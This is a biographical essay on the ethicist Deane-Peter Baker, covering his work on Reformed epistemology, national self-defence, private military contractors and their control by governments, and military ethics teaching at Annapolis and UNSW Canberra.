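# Deane-Peter Baker: from philosophy of religion in South Africa to military ethics and autonomous weapons at UNSW Canberra

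## Training and first posts in South Africa, to 2009

Deane-Peter Baker is Professor of Ethics at UNSW Canberra, the University of New South Wales campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy. He works on the ethics of armed conflict and publicly opposes a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. His views come up in that debate partly because he has taken part in it outside the university. His UNSW Canberra staff profile, *Professor Deane Baker*, lists the book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022) and a seat on the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a research network that advised delegations to the UN talks in Geneva.

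According to Small Wars Journal's *Deane-Peter Baker*, the fullest of his biographical notes, Baker took a BA with honours and two master's degrees, one in philosophy and one in political science, at the University of Natal in South Africa, later the University of KwaZulu-Natal. He then took a doctorate in philosophy at Macquarie University in Sydney, which The Conversation's *Deane-Peter Baker* dates to 2006. The same profile mentions service in the armed forces of Britain and South Africa. It gives no dates, rank or unit, and the other two profiles omit the service, so it is unclear when he served relative to his degrees and teaching posts.

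Baker was teaching before he finished his doctorate. Baker, Beck and Spurrett (2005) gave the School of Philosophy and Ethics at KwaZulu-Natal as their address in *Editorial*, which introduced an issue of the *South African Journal of Philosophy*. The three also signed editorials in the journal in 2004 and 2006. An author note on The Portobello Bookshop's website gives his rank at KwaZulu-Natal as Associate Professor of Ethics, but not when he reached it. He chaired the Ethics Society of South Africa from 2006 to 2008.

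### Taylor, Plantinga and the rationality of belief

Baker's earliest listed article, from 1999, concerns the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, whose *Sources of the Self* is a history of how modern people came to understand themselves. Beilby (2010), in *Baker, Tayloring Reformed Epistemology*, identifies three claims that Baker takes from the book: people cannot help seeing the world in moral terms, their values have a structure because each connects to some conception of the good, and morality must rest on a good incomparably higher than the others. Someone who leaves a well-paid job because it involves deceiving customers, for instance, is using honesty to judge what the money is worth. Taylor calls a good that people use to judge other goods in this way a "hypergood".

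In 2000 Baker published an article asking whether Charles Taylor's *Sources of the Self* was a "transcendental apologetic". A transcendental argument starts from a feature of experience that is hard to deny and reasons back to what must be true for that feature to exist. Here the argument would reason from moral experience to God. The critic Melissa Lane had found an implicit argument of this sort in Taylor's book and rejected it, but Baker thought it could be defended.

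Baker needed it for a different debate, about Reformed epistemology, the view that religious belief can be rational without any appeal to evidence or argument (*Reformed Epistemology*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The view takes its name from the Reformed, or Calvinist, tradition in theology, and its leading figure is the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga. Baker (2009) explains in *Wolterstorff’s Reformed Epistemology*, an article taken from his 2007 book, that the view opposes classical foundationalism. Classical foundationalists held that a rational person's beliefs all rest on things she simply sees to be true, such as 1 + 1 = 2, and reports of her own state of mind, such as that she is dizzy. She has to infer everything else from these. God's existence belongs to neither kind, so on this account anyone who believes in God without evidence is irrational. Reformed epistemologists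 hold that belief in God can also be "properly basic", meaning that a person can rationally hold it without inferring it from anything else.

The dispute depends on Plantinga's distinction between two objections to Christian belief. The *de facto* objection is that the belief is false, while the *de jure* objection is that it is irrational or otherwise defective as a belief, whether or not it is true. Nicholas Wolterstorff, another Reformed epistemologist, answered the *de jure* objection with the case of "Virginia", his pseudonym for a university teacher who became certain one day in February 1987 that God had given her a message for her pastor. She wondered whether she was mentally ill and saw a psychologist, who found no need for further sessions. Wolterstorff concluded that she was entitled to her belief because she had done everything she ought to have done to check it. Baker agreed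 with Plantinga that this kind of justification is too weak to answer the *de jure* objection.

Plantinga's answer relies on warrant, which is roughly whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. In his model, human beings have a *sensus divinitatis*, a natural capacity that produces beliefs about God much as eyesight produces beliefs about trees. Sin has damaged this capacity, and the Holy Spirit repairs it. If Christianity is true, then something like this is probably going on, and Christian beliefs have warrant. A critic therefore cannot call Christian belief unwarranted while staying neutral on whether Christianity is true, so the *de jure* objection depends on the *de facto* one.

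Baker admired this but thought it did not go far enough. In *Plantinga's Reformed epistemology* (2005) he argued that many, perhaps most, of the published objections to Plantinga were versions of a single complaint, which he called the "Inadequacy Thesis". The book that followed states the complaint more exactly, which is that followers of other religions can build models just like Plantinga's and declare their own beliefs warranted if true. Baker therefore expanded the *de jure* objection to include the question of why an unbeliever should take Christianity seriously enough to look into its truth, as well as whether the believer has done her duty as a thinker and whether her beliefs have warrant.

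In *Tayloring Reformed Epistemology*, Baker (2007) uses Taylor to answer that last question. If people unavoidably see the world in moral terms, if their moral outlook depends on hypergoods, and if theism gives the best account of where hypergoods come from, then an unbeliever has some reason to suspect that Christian beliefs come from a properly working capacity. Unlike anything Plantinga's model could offer, this reason does not presuppose God's existence. Plantinga helps Taylor in return, since sin's damage to human understanding would explain why people disagree so much about what moral experience amounts to. The publisher, SCM Press, does not present the book as a revised thesis, but Macquarie counts the 2005 article among its own research, so Baker's doctoral years and the book at least overlap in subject.

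Reviewers mostly liked the project but doubted the result. Beilby called the book "a resounding success" for the questions it raised, but objected that Taylor's argument works best against naturalism, the view that there is nothing beyond the natural world, since most theists and perhaps followers of some other religions could adopt it. This is the more damaging of his two criticisms, because Baker had turned to Taylor to get past the problem of rival religions. Baker had claimed only that the two thinkers support each other and that Taylor fills a gap. Beilby accepted the first claim but doubted the second. He also objected that a Christian who cannot interest an unbeliever has failed to persuade, which doesn't show that anything is wrong with her beliefs.

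A Dominican journal's reviewer of *Tayloring Reformed Epistemology* (2008) complained that Baker had removed the history on which Taylor's case depends and turned Taylor into a conventional philosopher of religion. Snell (2009), in *Alvin Plantinga, Charles Taylor, and Apologetics in a Secular Age*, went further and argued that Taylor's own *A Secular Age* undermines the test Baker had set. Morrison (2009), in *Book Review*, praised Baker for bringing together the analytic and Continental traditions, whose philosophers seldom engage with each other.

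### National defence after Rodin

The earliest paper on war in the university's list is Baker's *Moral Asymmetry in Contemporary Warfare* (2005), in the journal *Theoria*. From then on he wrote about both war and religion. His framework for war was just war theory, which concerns when and how war may morally be fought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its two halves are traditionally called *jus ad bellum*, the morality of a war as a whole, and *jus in bello*, the morality of acts within it. On the traditional view, national defence is the clearest case of a just cause.

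Most people assume that a state may defend itself because a person may. The philosopher David Rodin argued in *War and Self-Defense* (2002) that this step from person to state fails. *Extending Just War Theory* (2007), a paper Baker wrote with his KwaZulu-Natal colleague Deborah Roberts, sets out Rodin's reasons.

One way to make the step is to reduce national defence to personal defence. An army might be just many people defending themselves at once, or the state might protect its citizens as a parent protects a child. But states claim the right to fight even when no citizen's life is in immediate danger, and even when fighting will put citizens in more danger than surrender would. Suppose an invader credibly promises to kill nobody so long as nobody resists. Steinhoff sets out to refute Rodin's position in *Rodin on Self-Defense and the “Myth” of National Self-Defense*, and on his account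 it commits Rodin to saying that the state must then give up its territory.

The other way is by analogy. The state has something of its own to protect, usually described as the common life of its people, and Rodin considered what might make that life worth a war. He rejected order because a conqueror can also keep order, and the defender needs a reason to fight for *this* order. He also rejected the relativist's claim that outsiders cannot judge another culture and so should leave it alone, because the relativist has to exempt the duty of non-interference from his own relativism. Self-determination, Michael Walzer's candidate, looked better, but only democracies really offer it, while just war theory grants nearly every state the right of defence. Rodin wanted a value that people in any culture can recognise and that still gives a reason to defend one particular community. He found none,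 and his later essay *The Myth of National Self-Defence* maintains the position stated in its title.

Baker replied in 2006 with "Defending the Common Life", in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*. According to Baker and Roberts's later description, he argued that Taylor's conception of the human being could ground the right. Such an argument could start from a passage they quote, in which Taylor says that free individuals can become and remain what they are only within a certain kind of culture. That culture exists in institutions such as universities, law courts and newspapers, which in turn need power grids and sewage plants. On this reasoning, a state that defends its institutions defends something its citizens need in order to be the kind of persons they are, even if the invader never threatens their lives.

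With Roberts he then tried a second foundation, the capabilities approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum had developed to think about poverty and development. Its advocates judge a society by what people are really able to do and be. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, among them life, bodily health, practical reason, play and control over one's environment. A capability in her full sense requires both a developed ability and circumstances that allow its use, so someone who has learned to reason but is not allowed to speak has only the first. She argues that a life below a certain threshold of these capabilities falls short of human dignity, and that citizens may demand that their governments lift them above that threshold.

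Baker and Roberts thought the list met Rodin's demand. It is universal, because people anywhere can see that others need these things, and also particular, because Nussbaum gives a special place to affiliation, the capability to live with and care about others, which people can exercise only in an actual community with its own habits. They drew here on ubuntu, the African idea that a person is a person through other persons. If the purpose of the state is to secure the capabilities, then it has a duty, and therefore a right, to defend the communities that make them possible. The same reasoning allows humanitarian intervention, which traditional just war theory tends to treat as an exception, because a government that commits or permits atrocities has given up the basis of its right to resist.

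Baker and Roberts offered this argument as a sketch. One weakness is that they derive the right of defence from the duty to secure capabilities, but let most states that fail in that duty keep the right. A state loses it only in extreme cases, when a population is suffering serious harm that the state cannot or will not stop. They are cautious because nobody has a final version of Nussbaum's list of capabilities, and each nation's citizens must do most of the work of applying it. This spares undemocratic states the objection Rodin had made to Walzer, but it does not identify anything in a repressive state that makes it worth defending. Rodin's bloodless invader also remains a problem. An occupier who kept the schools and hospitals open could leave much of the list intact, and the case for defence would then rest almost entirely on affiliation.

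Other replies to Rodin avoided the difficulty by locating the value in the state itself. *National Defense and State Personality* (2009), for example, holds that a state has its own moral personality, including a conception of the good life, which it may defend. Baker and Roberts kept closer to Rodin's requirement that any justification be grounded in the lives of individuals. In a companion paper of 2008, they applied the capabilities approach to *jus in bello*, using Operation Cobra II, the 2003 ground invasion of Iraq, as their case study.

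### Advice on South African defence

Baker also worked on war as a practical matter. He was a consultant to the Reserve Forces Division of the South African National Defence Force and to the South African Army's Future Vision Planning Office, though Small Wars Journal gives no dates for either role. What he thought the force needed is plain from Baker (2006), in *The Future of Warfighting*, a long review of two books on modern combat. (UNSW Canberra lists this article and the 2007 paper with Roberts under 2011; the original volumes carry the earlier dates.)

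Many analysts at the time believed that precision weapons and networked computers had transformed war. In one of the books, Stephen Biddle tested this idea against data on sixteen wars between 1900 and 1992 and found that neither better technology nor larger numbers predicted victory much better than chance. He attributed victory instead to skill in a set of methods dating from 1918, including cover, dispersion and the close coordination of infantry, armour and artillery. Baker judged this "exactly right". He argued that South Africa would be far better served by a small force that had mastered these methods than by a large one that had not, and that it should not rely on its new Gripen fighters while neglecting training and logistics. He also argued that sending soldiers into modern combat without such training would be deeply unethical.

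The other book, by Alice Hills, dealt with fighting in cities. Hills saw no evidence that new technologies, including unmanned robotic weapons, had yet fundamentally changed urban combat. Baker agreed, but he rejected her view that ideas such as civil society were irrelevant once the fighting started. In a humanitarian intervention, he argued, those ideas define success, so commanders cannot set them aside until afterwards. He wrote that soldiers had always thought of ethics as a boundary within which they were free to pursue victory. He wanted instead to "put ethics at the core of warfighting itself", in a form answerable to African traditions such as ubuntu. He put off explaining how an officer would then fight differently. He suggested that work on the ethics of development might supply the framework, and he took up that suggestion in his papers with Roberts.

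His other writing on defence was closer to policy analysis. In 2007 he wrote on the African Union's standby force and Somalia, and on a new model of relations between African governments and their armies. In 2009, with S. Maeresera, he gave reasons to doubt that southern Africa's regional brigade would intervene in its own member states. After leaving South Africa, he published two guides for its national planning commission and a co-edited book on counterinsurgency, all in 2010. The historical study *The evolution of resistance and counterinsurgency in the South African state, 1899-1948* (2023) starts from Baker and Mark O'Neill's argument in that book that counterinsurgency is a contested idea in South Africa because it was used for so long against the country's own people.

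After two visiting fellowships in America, Baker took up a post at the United States Naval Academy in January 2010. By then he had also begun to publish on mercenaries.

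## Private military force and the American years, 2005–2012

In 2005 Baker gave a seminar paper at KwaZulu-Natal on whether private warriors, people who use armed force for a company instead of a national army, can be ethical. That year he also visited the North Carolina training site of Blackwater, an American firm that sold armed protection and military training. He published his answer in 2008 as a chapter of *Private Military and Security Companies*, a collection he edited with Andrew Alexandra and Marina Caparini.

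By then the war in Iraq had made the question urgent. According to Feldman's Oxford doctoral thesis, *War and Privatization* (2011), the United States had about one contractor for every twenty-five soldiers in the Gulf War of 1991 and one for every ten when it invaded Afghanistan and Iraq. Contractors later outnumbered soldiers in both countries. Many drove trucks, cooked or repaired vehicles, but some carried guns, and Blackwater's employees fired their weapons on 195 occasions between 2005 and 2007. Fabre, a philosopher who also defended mercenaries under certain conditions, gives a figure of about 20,000 contractors in Iraq at the end of 2006, presumably for a narrower group. That was still about three times the number of regular British soldiers there.

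Baker came to the subject from African peacekeeping. His 2007 master's thesis in politics, *Private Military Companies and Civil-Military Relations Theory*, written after his doctorate, begins with Somalia, where the African Union planned to send some 8,000 peacekeepers but only Uganda had contributed any. In March 2006 Cofer Black, Blackwater's vice chairman, had suggested that his company could supply a brigade-sized force for such crises. Baker made this his test case because a company that sells combat itself is the hardest kind to defend. He expected demand for such companies to grow, because rich countries increasingly wanted someone to stop atrocities abroad but were less and less willing to lose their own soldiers doing it.

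The thesis relies heavily on the work of Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University. Baker's first American post was also at Duke, as a visiting fellow of the Triangle Institute for Security Studies in the winter of 2007–8. From January through March 2009, according to Small Wars Journal, he was a visiting research fellow at the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute. Stephen Biddle, whose book on modern combat Baker had praised, had once worked there. Baker was then an assistant professor of philosophy at the US Naval Academy in Annapolis from January 2010 to June 2012.

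*Just Warriors, Inc.*, his book on private force, appeared in November 2010, during his first year there. UNSW Canberra's profile of him dates the book to 2011 in its publication list and, mistakenly, to 2020 in its text. Baker (2010) argues that there is a compelling moral case for continuing to use private warriors. He had worked out the main steps of the argument in his thesis, and the book's chapters largely follow the same order.

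### What is wrong with being a mercenary?

The title comes from the philosopher Tony Coady, who had imagined a company called "Just Warriors Inc" whose members take pay but fight only for just causes. It is also a pun. Baker (2011) explains in an essay that contracted combatants, his neutral term for people others call mercenaries, are "just" combatants in the sense of "merely". Whether they are also morally just depends on the same things as it does for a soldier.

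Baker used Uwe Steinhoff's definition of a mercenary as someone under contract to provide military services to a group other than his own, and ready to do so even if that means fighting. He did not think every contractor fits this description. He chose mercenaries as the worst case, reasoning that if there is nothing inherently wrong with them, there is almost certainly nothing inherently wrong with contractors who guard a convoy. Private military companies usually insist that they are not mercenaries. A post published by Oxford University Press (2014) rejects this distinction because mercenaries too could be professional, work closely with states and have a flashy corporate image.

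Baker also distinguished whether hiring mercenaries has bad results from whether being a mercenary is wrong even when the results are good. He took up the second question first, because if being a mercenary is wrong in itself, governments should outlaw the trade and need not ask how to control it.

Most of the objections he considered go back to Machiavelli's *The Prince*. Machiavelli complained that mercenaries lack ferocity. Baker replied that squeamishness might make someone a poor soldier but hardly a wicked one, and could even be a merit, because people who fight for a nation or a creed may be quicker to demonise the enemy. Machiavelli also distrusted mercenaries because he thought power would tempt them. Baker answered that it tempts national armies at least as much, and that foreigners have less reason to want to rule the country that hired them. In his 2011 essay he added that national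 forces have carried out far more coups and atrocities than contracted combatants. That is probably true, but national forces are also far larger, so the totals do not show which kind of soldier is more dangerous.

Baker spent longest on the remaining complaint, which is about motive. Fighting for money cannot be the whole problem, because most people work for money and regular soldiers are paid. The problem may be caring about money above everything else. The philosophers Tony Lynch and Adrian Walsh call someone who does this a "lucrepath". Baker agreed that lucrepaths are objectionable but saw no reason to think that mercenaries must be lucrepaths, or that soldiers cannot be. Some well-known mercenaries seem to have fought mainly for adventure.

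Baker also rejected the objection that mercenaries lack a motive they ought to have, such as devotion to a just cause. Many soldiers lack it too, he argued, and a mercenary could have it. His favourite example is the Flying Tigers, American pilots who fought for China against Japan under contract before the United States entered the Second World War. He also denied that a fighter must belong to the people he defends, since that would put UN peacekeepers at fault, along with the soldiers who drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. Nor did he think all these failings together condemn the mercenary, because a South African rifleman on peacekeeping duty in Sudan might easily have every one of them.

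Baker's main addition to this debate concerns the old insult that mercenaries are "the whores of war". He took the comparison to mean that each trade violates a proper relationship. On a conservative view, sex belongs in marriage, and by analogy fighting belongs to the relationship between citizen and state. Baker saw no good reason to accept the claim about fighting. Suppose Jane has to walk at night through a dangerous neighbourhood where the police are ineffective, so she pays a nightclub bouncer to go with her, and he saves her from an attacker. People might admire him more if he had done it for free, but nobody would think he had acted wrongly.

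The story of Jane shows that taking payment need not make it wrong to defend another person. It shows less about war, where the people who hire the defenders also choose the enemy and may be wrong about him. Drawing on his earlier debate with David Rodin, Baker also argued that if a state's right to use force rests on protecting human development, as he thought, then states have no special claim to use it. Readers who reject his answer to Rodin will not find this argument persuasive.

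Baker concluded, with Lynch and Walsh, that a good mercenary is logically possible and psychologically believable. This modest result refutes the claim that mercenaries are bad by nature, but leaves open how many are good.

The 2011 essay takes the argument further. Baker was replying to a resolution in which the UN Human Rights Council called mercenaries a threat to peace and human rights however anyone used them. He compared this to condemning boxcutters because hijackers had used them to seize aircraft. In his view the Council should have aimed at whoever hires fighters to violate human rights, whether the fighters are contractors, militias or regular soldiers. One reader objected that mercenaries, unlike tools, can choose. The objection is a good one, and it fits Baker's own argument better than the boxcutter does, since what makes Coady's imaginary company just is that it turns some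 jobs down. (Baker later reused parts of his case for private warriors in defending autonomous weapons, to which the comparison with tools applies more naturally.)

### Controlling a hired army

Even if mercenaries can be good people, hiring them might be bad for a democracy. The journalist Jeremy Scahill, one of the industry's fiercest critics, asked whether outsourcing military force undermines the nation-state and its sovereignty. The political scientist Peter W. Singer argued that a government that delegates defence to companies gives up an essential responsibility.

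Baker answered these worries with Feaver's agency theory. The political scientist Samuel Huntington had argued in 1957 that soldiers obey civilians because obedience is part of their professional identity. On that view private companies look alarming, since nothing guarantees that they will share the ethos. Feaver started instead from employment, though he did not deny that ethos matters. An employer (the "principal") hires a worker (the "agent") whose interests differ from her own and whom she cannot watch all the time. The agent "works" or "shirks" depending on whether he expects her to catch and punish him for shirking.

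Suppose a government hires a firm to protect food convoys for a year. Its officials cannot ride in every truck, so they do not know whether the guards shoot too readily or whether the convoys still need guards. The firm shirks whenever it follows its own interests at the government's expense, even if it never disobeys an order. To prevent this, the government can choose a firm with a good record, limit the use of force in the contract, send inspectors, and listen to journalists and rival firms. If the firm shirks anyway, the government can withhold payment, cancel the contract or prosecute the guards.

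Baker went through Feaver's methods of monitoring and punishment and found that each could apply to companies as well as to armies. As an example, he used the US response after Blackwater guards were accused of killing 13 civilians in Baghdad in September 2007. The US Secretary of State ordered cameras for the company's vehicles, recordings of its radio traffic and federal agents to accompany its diplomatic convoys.

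He did find one important difference between the two kinds of agent. An army is paid whether or not it fights, so it has reason to avoid deploying and to overstate what an operation would cost. A company earns money only when it deploys, so it has reason to understate the cost and exaggerate the benefits. Baker thought a government could deal with this by paying another company for advice, on terms that gave the adviser nothing if the operation went ahead.

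Baker thought companies would be easier to control in some ways. They would give up independence for profit, they lack the public reverence that helps generals resist politicians, and a government can replace them. He also counted their eagerness to deploy slightly in their favour, because elected civilians have what Feaver calls "the right to be wrong" and need agents who will carry out their decisions. This last argument is weak, because a company that is keen to fight is responsive only to a government that wants to fight, and such a government may most need advice against fighting.

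Baker argued that in every democracy citizens already delegate to politicians, who delegate to an army, and that nobody calls this an abdication of sovereignty. He suggested in a footnote that social contract theory may require the state to be only the sole buyer of force, rather than the sole supplier, as people usually assume. If so, a state could hire all its soldiers from companies and remain sovereign, provided nobody else could hire them. Baker called this a hunch and did not develop it.

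The book almost certainly uses the same theory. Baker's fifth chapter is titled "The Right to be Wrong", and the next two are "Contracting and Delegation" and "Command and Control", which match the subjects of the thesis.

Throughout the thesis Baker says his claim is conceptual. He shows that a government could control a private army, not that governments do. He acknowledges, for instance, that the United States had awarded important contracts without competition, although much of his case depends on a market in which firms expose each other's failings and governments can switch between them. He also sets aside the worry that a president might use contractors to get around the legislature, because he sees this as a problem of politicians' accountability, not of their control over the companies. The distinction is fair, but many critics of the industry were concerned with exactly this problem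 when they spoke of accountability.

Feldman would allow contractors to serve in the ranks if the state regulates them properly, but not to command, a distinction Baker did not make. Commanders need to be able to punish their subordinates, sometimes with imprisonment, and in Feldman's view only public officials should have that power. Baker had shown how a state might punish a company and its employees, and he welcomed the 2006 extension of American military law to contractors, but Feldman is concerned with discipline inside the unit. If Feldman is right, a state could hire Blackwater's men to serve under public officials, but not Black's ready-made brigade, which would come with its own commanders.

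Booksellers' pages for the book quote two reviews. One, in *Ethical Perspectives*, called it "thorough, well-argued and pleasant to read", and the other, in *Political Studies Review*, considered its case important and timely. Publishers choose such extracts to sell books, so they are a poor guide to any reservations the reviewers had.

### Common ground with Pattison

James Pattison, a British political theorist, was more doubtful about private force. In *Just War Theory and the Privatization of Military Force* (2008), he examined the claim that contractors violate the just war requirement of right intention. He also argued that hiring them is largely consistent with the requirement of legitimate authority but undermines two of the main reasons for that requirement.

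Our World's *The Hazards of Going to War for Profit* sets out objections that no regulation could remove. One is that contractors are more likely than soldiers to fight mainly for money. Baker's reply that a mercenary *need* not be a lucrepath does not answer this claim about likelihood. Another is that companies can more easily refuse work. In 1992 the UN reportedly asked the firm DSL for 7,000 people to protect relief convoys in Somalia, and DSL declined. This is awkward for Baker, because the freedom that lets a company refuse an unjust war also lets it refuse a just war that is unprofitable.

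Baker and Pattison nevertheless co-wrote an article on the "principled case" for hiring such companies to protect human rights abroad, which the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* published in 2012. Earlier debate had mostly been about practical problems, but they asked whether a state that outsources a humanitarian intervention abdicates its own duty, and whether it might even have reason to prefer contractors to its own soldiers.

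Baker's thesis already contained the beginnings of an answer to each. A state that delegates a task can keep control of it, so it has not necessarily abandoned its duty. The state also owes protection to all its citizens, including soldiers, which is a reason to send someone else into danger. Coady had found this second argument in Thomas More's *Utopia*, whose citizens prefer to hire foreigners to fight their wars. One objection is that contractors' lives matter too. A defender of hiring them can say that contractors chose the particular job and its pay, though volunteer soldiers also chose a dangerous career.

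Limiting the case in this way helps explain how the two could write it together. A person can believe that hiring a company to stop a massacre is acceptable in principle and still expect most companies, under most contracts, to do it badly. Humanitarian intervention also suits the argument because the alternative is often that nobody intervenes. The argument gives much less support to hiring private forces for other wars.

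### Teaching ethics at the academies

At Annapolis, Baker taught people who would soon have to make decisions about force themselves. Every midshipman takes an ethics course. Bray's *What I Have Learned Teaching Ethics to Midshipmen* describes the course at a later time, when philosophers taught ethical theory on Mondays and serving or retired officers led case-study discussions in the week's other two classes.

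In "Making good better", a 2012 article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, Baker proposed changes to the core ethics courses at the American service academies. He criticised the use of historical case studies. One problem with case studies, according to Hennessey (2016) in *The Rock of Transfer*, is hindsight bias. Students who know how an incident ended tend to judge the officer by the result, which the officer did not know when deciding. They also get more practice at assessing other people's decisions than at making their own.

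Baker wanted to replace these cases with simulations. Students would work through invented scenarios that formed one continuing story, and decide at each stage what to do. The scenarios could borrow from real events, but nobody in the class would know the outcome, and teachers could change the story as the world changed. He wanted philosophers and senior officers to teach the course as partners, and he recommended software for diagramming arguments.

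He also wanted students to have a simple method, which he called ethical triangulation, for applying the theories they learned on the course. A student examines a choice by asking what duties and principles apply, what a person of good character would do, and what the consequences would be. An officer deciding whether to report a friend's false maintenance record, for example, would consider the duty to be honest, what loyalty and courage require, and the risk to whoever uses the equipment next. The aim is practical wisdom, the ability to judge well in a particular situation.

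Hennessey presents the proposal as an alternative to what another writer, Miller, calls the "technician model" of military ethics, in which students expect a procedure to turn the facts into an approved solution. Triangulation could become such a procedure if students treated it as three boxes to tick. The simulations are probably the better safeguard, since they make students commit to a decision before anyone can tell them the answer. Neither Hennessey's discussion nor Baker's proposal, as she describes it, includes a test of whether students taught this way behave better as officers. After nearly three years of teaching the Naval Academy's course, Bray still wondered whether it even correlated with better conduct.

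## Teaching and advising the Australian Defence Force, from 2012

Baker left Annapolis in June 2012 for similar work in Canberra. The Australian Defence Force Academy trains future officers of the navy, army and air force, and UNSW Canberra provides their degree courses. UNSW Canberra's *International ethics* presents the university's closeness to the military as a research advantage. Ned Dobos, who has led the university's international ethics research group with Baker, nonetheless argues that many states might do better without armed forces, because few are likely to need them against an invader and a standing military creates dangers such as coups.

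Sources differ on Baker's rank in his first years. Small Wars Journal lists him as a senior lecturer and deputy head of school, while his profile in The Conversation has "Senior Lecturer" at the top and "Lecturer" in its list of posts. By 2014 he was a senior lecturer, teaching mainly the academy's cadets and midshipmen, and held a research fellowship at the University of Johannesburg. He was still an associate professor in December 2024, when he published *Disaster happens when soldiers don’t act ethically* with David Whetham and Heather Lum, so his promotion to professor probably came later. He is also a senior visiting research fellow at the King's College London Centre for Military Ethics, which Whetham directs.

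His students now include officers at every stage of their careers. According to UNSW Canberra, he contributes to ethics teaching on the Australian Command and Staff Course and on the Defence Strategic Studies Course, the most senior course the Australian Defence Force (ADF) runs.

### A textbook and an online course

Baker (2015) edited *Key Concepts in Military Ethics*, a book of 38 very short chapters for military personnel and readers with no background in the subject. It begins with the main ethical theories, moves through the military's place in society and the rules of war, and ends with newer problems such as cyber warfare. An officer who needs to think about surrender and detention can read that chapter alone, but chapters this short have little room to settle the disputes they introduce.

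Baker wrote the introduction, the conclusion and, according to the university's list, ten of the chapters, including those on conscription, collateral damage, illegal orders and ethical triangulation. The list doesn't credit him with the chapters on private military contractors or autonomous weapons, the two subjects he is best known for.

The publisher describes the book as based on an online course, though the book came out first, on 30 December 2015. The course, "Military Ethics: An Introduction", opened on the FutureLearn platform on 29 February 2016 and was free to anyone, as Soldier Systems Daily announced in *Educational Opportunity* (2016). In the course, Baker travels to interview soldiers, philosophers and officials. According to The Conversation's profile of him, it is the world's first massive open online course on military ethics.

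King's later reused the material. *Key Concepts in Military Ethics*, from the King's Centre for Military Ethics, is a 20-part course for military colleges, with videos and readings from both universities and guides for classroom tutors. The two universities also built a course for the Colombian military as it adjusted to the end of a long internal conflict, according to the PLuS Alliance's *AUKUS joint continuing professional development in military ethics*.

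### Ethical triangulation and its rivals

Ethical triangulation, which Baker proposed in 2012, combines three ethical theories, as an earlier method in military teaching had done. In *The Use of the “Ethical Triangle” in Military Ethical Decision Making*, Kem (2006) offered the US Army a model built from principles, consequences and virtues.

*How do you make a good ethical decision?*, a British teaching card from the King's Centre for Military Ethics, breaks the method into five steps. The user reviews the facts, lists the options, examines each option from the three perspectives, compares the options again and chooses one.

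Suppose six soldiers are watching a road from a hidden position when a boy herding goats walks into it. He is about twelve and unarmed. His village, where the enemy has fighters, is an hour away on foot, and the patrol's helicopters are two hours away. The patrol leader could kill the boy, hold him, let him go and keep watching the road, or let him go and withdraw the patrol.

The leader considers duties first. The law forbids him to kill a civilian, so he discards that option whatever its benefits. His duty not to harm or frighten the boy conflicts with his duty to protect his soldiers. Next he considers consequences. If he lets the boy go, the fighters may arrive before the helicopters do. If he holds him, the boy's family may come looking and find the patrol. According to the card, people predict badly when their own interests are at stake, and the leader's life is at stake here. Then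 he considers character, and asks himself whether he wants to hold the boy for safety's sake or because he can't bear to give up the mission. When he compares the options again, he may see a better one. He could call the helicopters now, keep the boy warm and fed until they are close, and release him as the patrol leaves, in which case the mission fails but probably nobody dies.

The main moral decision in this example comes at the start, when the leader rules out killing the boy. In Baker's 2012 version, as Hennessey describes it, the three perspectives receive equal consideration. On the King's card, a legal or moral "red line" removes an option before anyone counts its benefits. The card's version is safer for a soldier under pressure, but it lets one of the three perspectives override the others. Once the forbidden options are gone, the method has no rule for cases in which the perspectives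 still conflict. The user has to rely on practical wisdom, which, according to the card, comes with practice.

Baker defended the method against three rivals in *Ethics at War*. Baker, Black and colleagues (2023) each proposed a way for soldiers to make ethical decisions and then assessed the others' proposals, often critically, according to the publisher. Rufus Black, now vice-chancellor of the University of Tasmania, argued for an approach based on natural law, a tradition that reasons from goods that matter to everyone, such as life and friendship. Iain King's method is close to utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for people's welfare. The fourth contributor was Roger Herbert, a former US Navy SEAL officer who had taught ethics at Annapolis. Whetham closed the book by identifying where the four agreed and disagreed.

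Someone who relies on a single theory can object that the three theories used in triangulation contradict each other, so an officer who consults all of them consults at least two that are false. A defender can reply that officers have no time to find out which theory is true, and that they can use each one to catch mistakes they would miss with the others. For instance, a simple utilitarian would have to weigh the goatherd's life against the lives of six soldiers, and triangulation prevents that. But this defence works only if the duties the officer starts from are the right ones, and in triangulation those duties come from law and professional codes.

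If the publisher is right that Black's approach heavily shaped the framework the ADF adopted, it has had more influence on the force than Baker's. But Baker was on the expert panel for the ADF's 2021 ethics doctrine, and he is the only scholar who also served on the panel for its character doctrine. The record of his appointments doesn't show which passages in either document are due to him.

### Personal morality and the professional ethic

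In *Citizen Killings* (2016) Baker asked which killings by private citizens a liberal state may permit. He held that the state exists mainly to protect life and must stay neutral between reasonable moral views. Where it cannot stay neutral, it should choose the policy that risks the lesser wrong. He concluded that a state may not stop its citizens from fighting abroad for a just cause, even as mercenaries. He also concluded that it should outlaw abortion, because wrongly permitting the killing of children would be worse than wrongly forcing women to bear them. In his review, Brennan admired Baker for following liberal premises to conclusions that most liberals would reject. He objected mainly to a later chapter, which he read as arguing that citizens may use violence to stop abortion clinics. Baker had argued only that a neutral state must allow for the possibility that abortion is murder.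 Individuals have no duty to be neutral, so Brennan could not see how that argument showed anything about what they may do.

Unlike a liberal state, which can try to stay neutral between its citizens' moralities, an army has to ask all its members to act on one ethic. Baker's next book, *Morality and Ethics at War*, addresses this problem. Baker (2020) describes a "yawning gap" between the professional military ethic and the varied moral frameworks that give people in a multicultural society their sense of who they are. This resembles Charles Taylor's account of identity, the subject of Baker's first articles. If Taylor is right that people's deepest values make them who they are, a recruit cannot simply replace her values with the army's during basic training.

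The gap can do harm in two ways. A soldier who grew up believing that loyalty to friends comes first may lie to protect one who has beaten a prisoner. Such abuses can turn a population against the force and lose a campaign, which is what Baker means by operational and strategic failure. Another soldier may follow every rule and still suffer. If he lawfully shoots a teenager who is aiming a rifle at him, he has done nothing wrong by the profession's standards, but he may feel that killing a child went against his own morality. Psychologists use the term "moral injury" for the lasting distress of people who have done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs.

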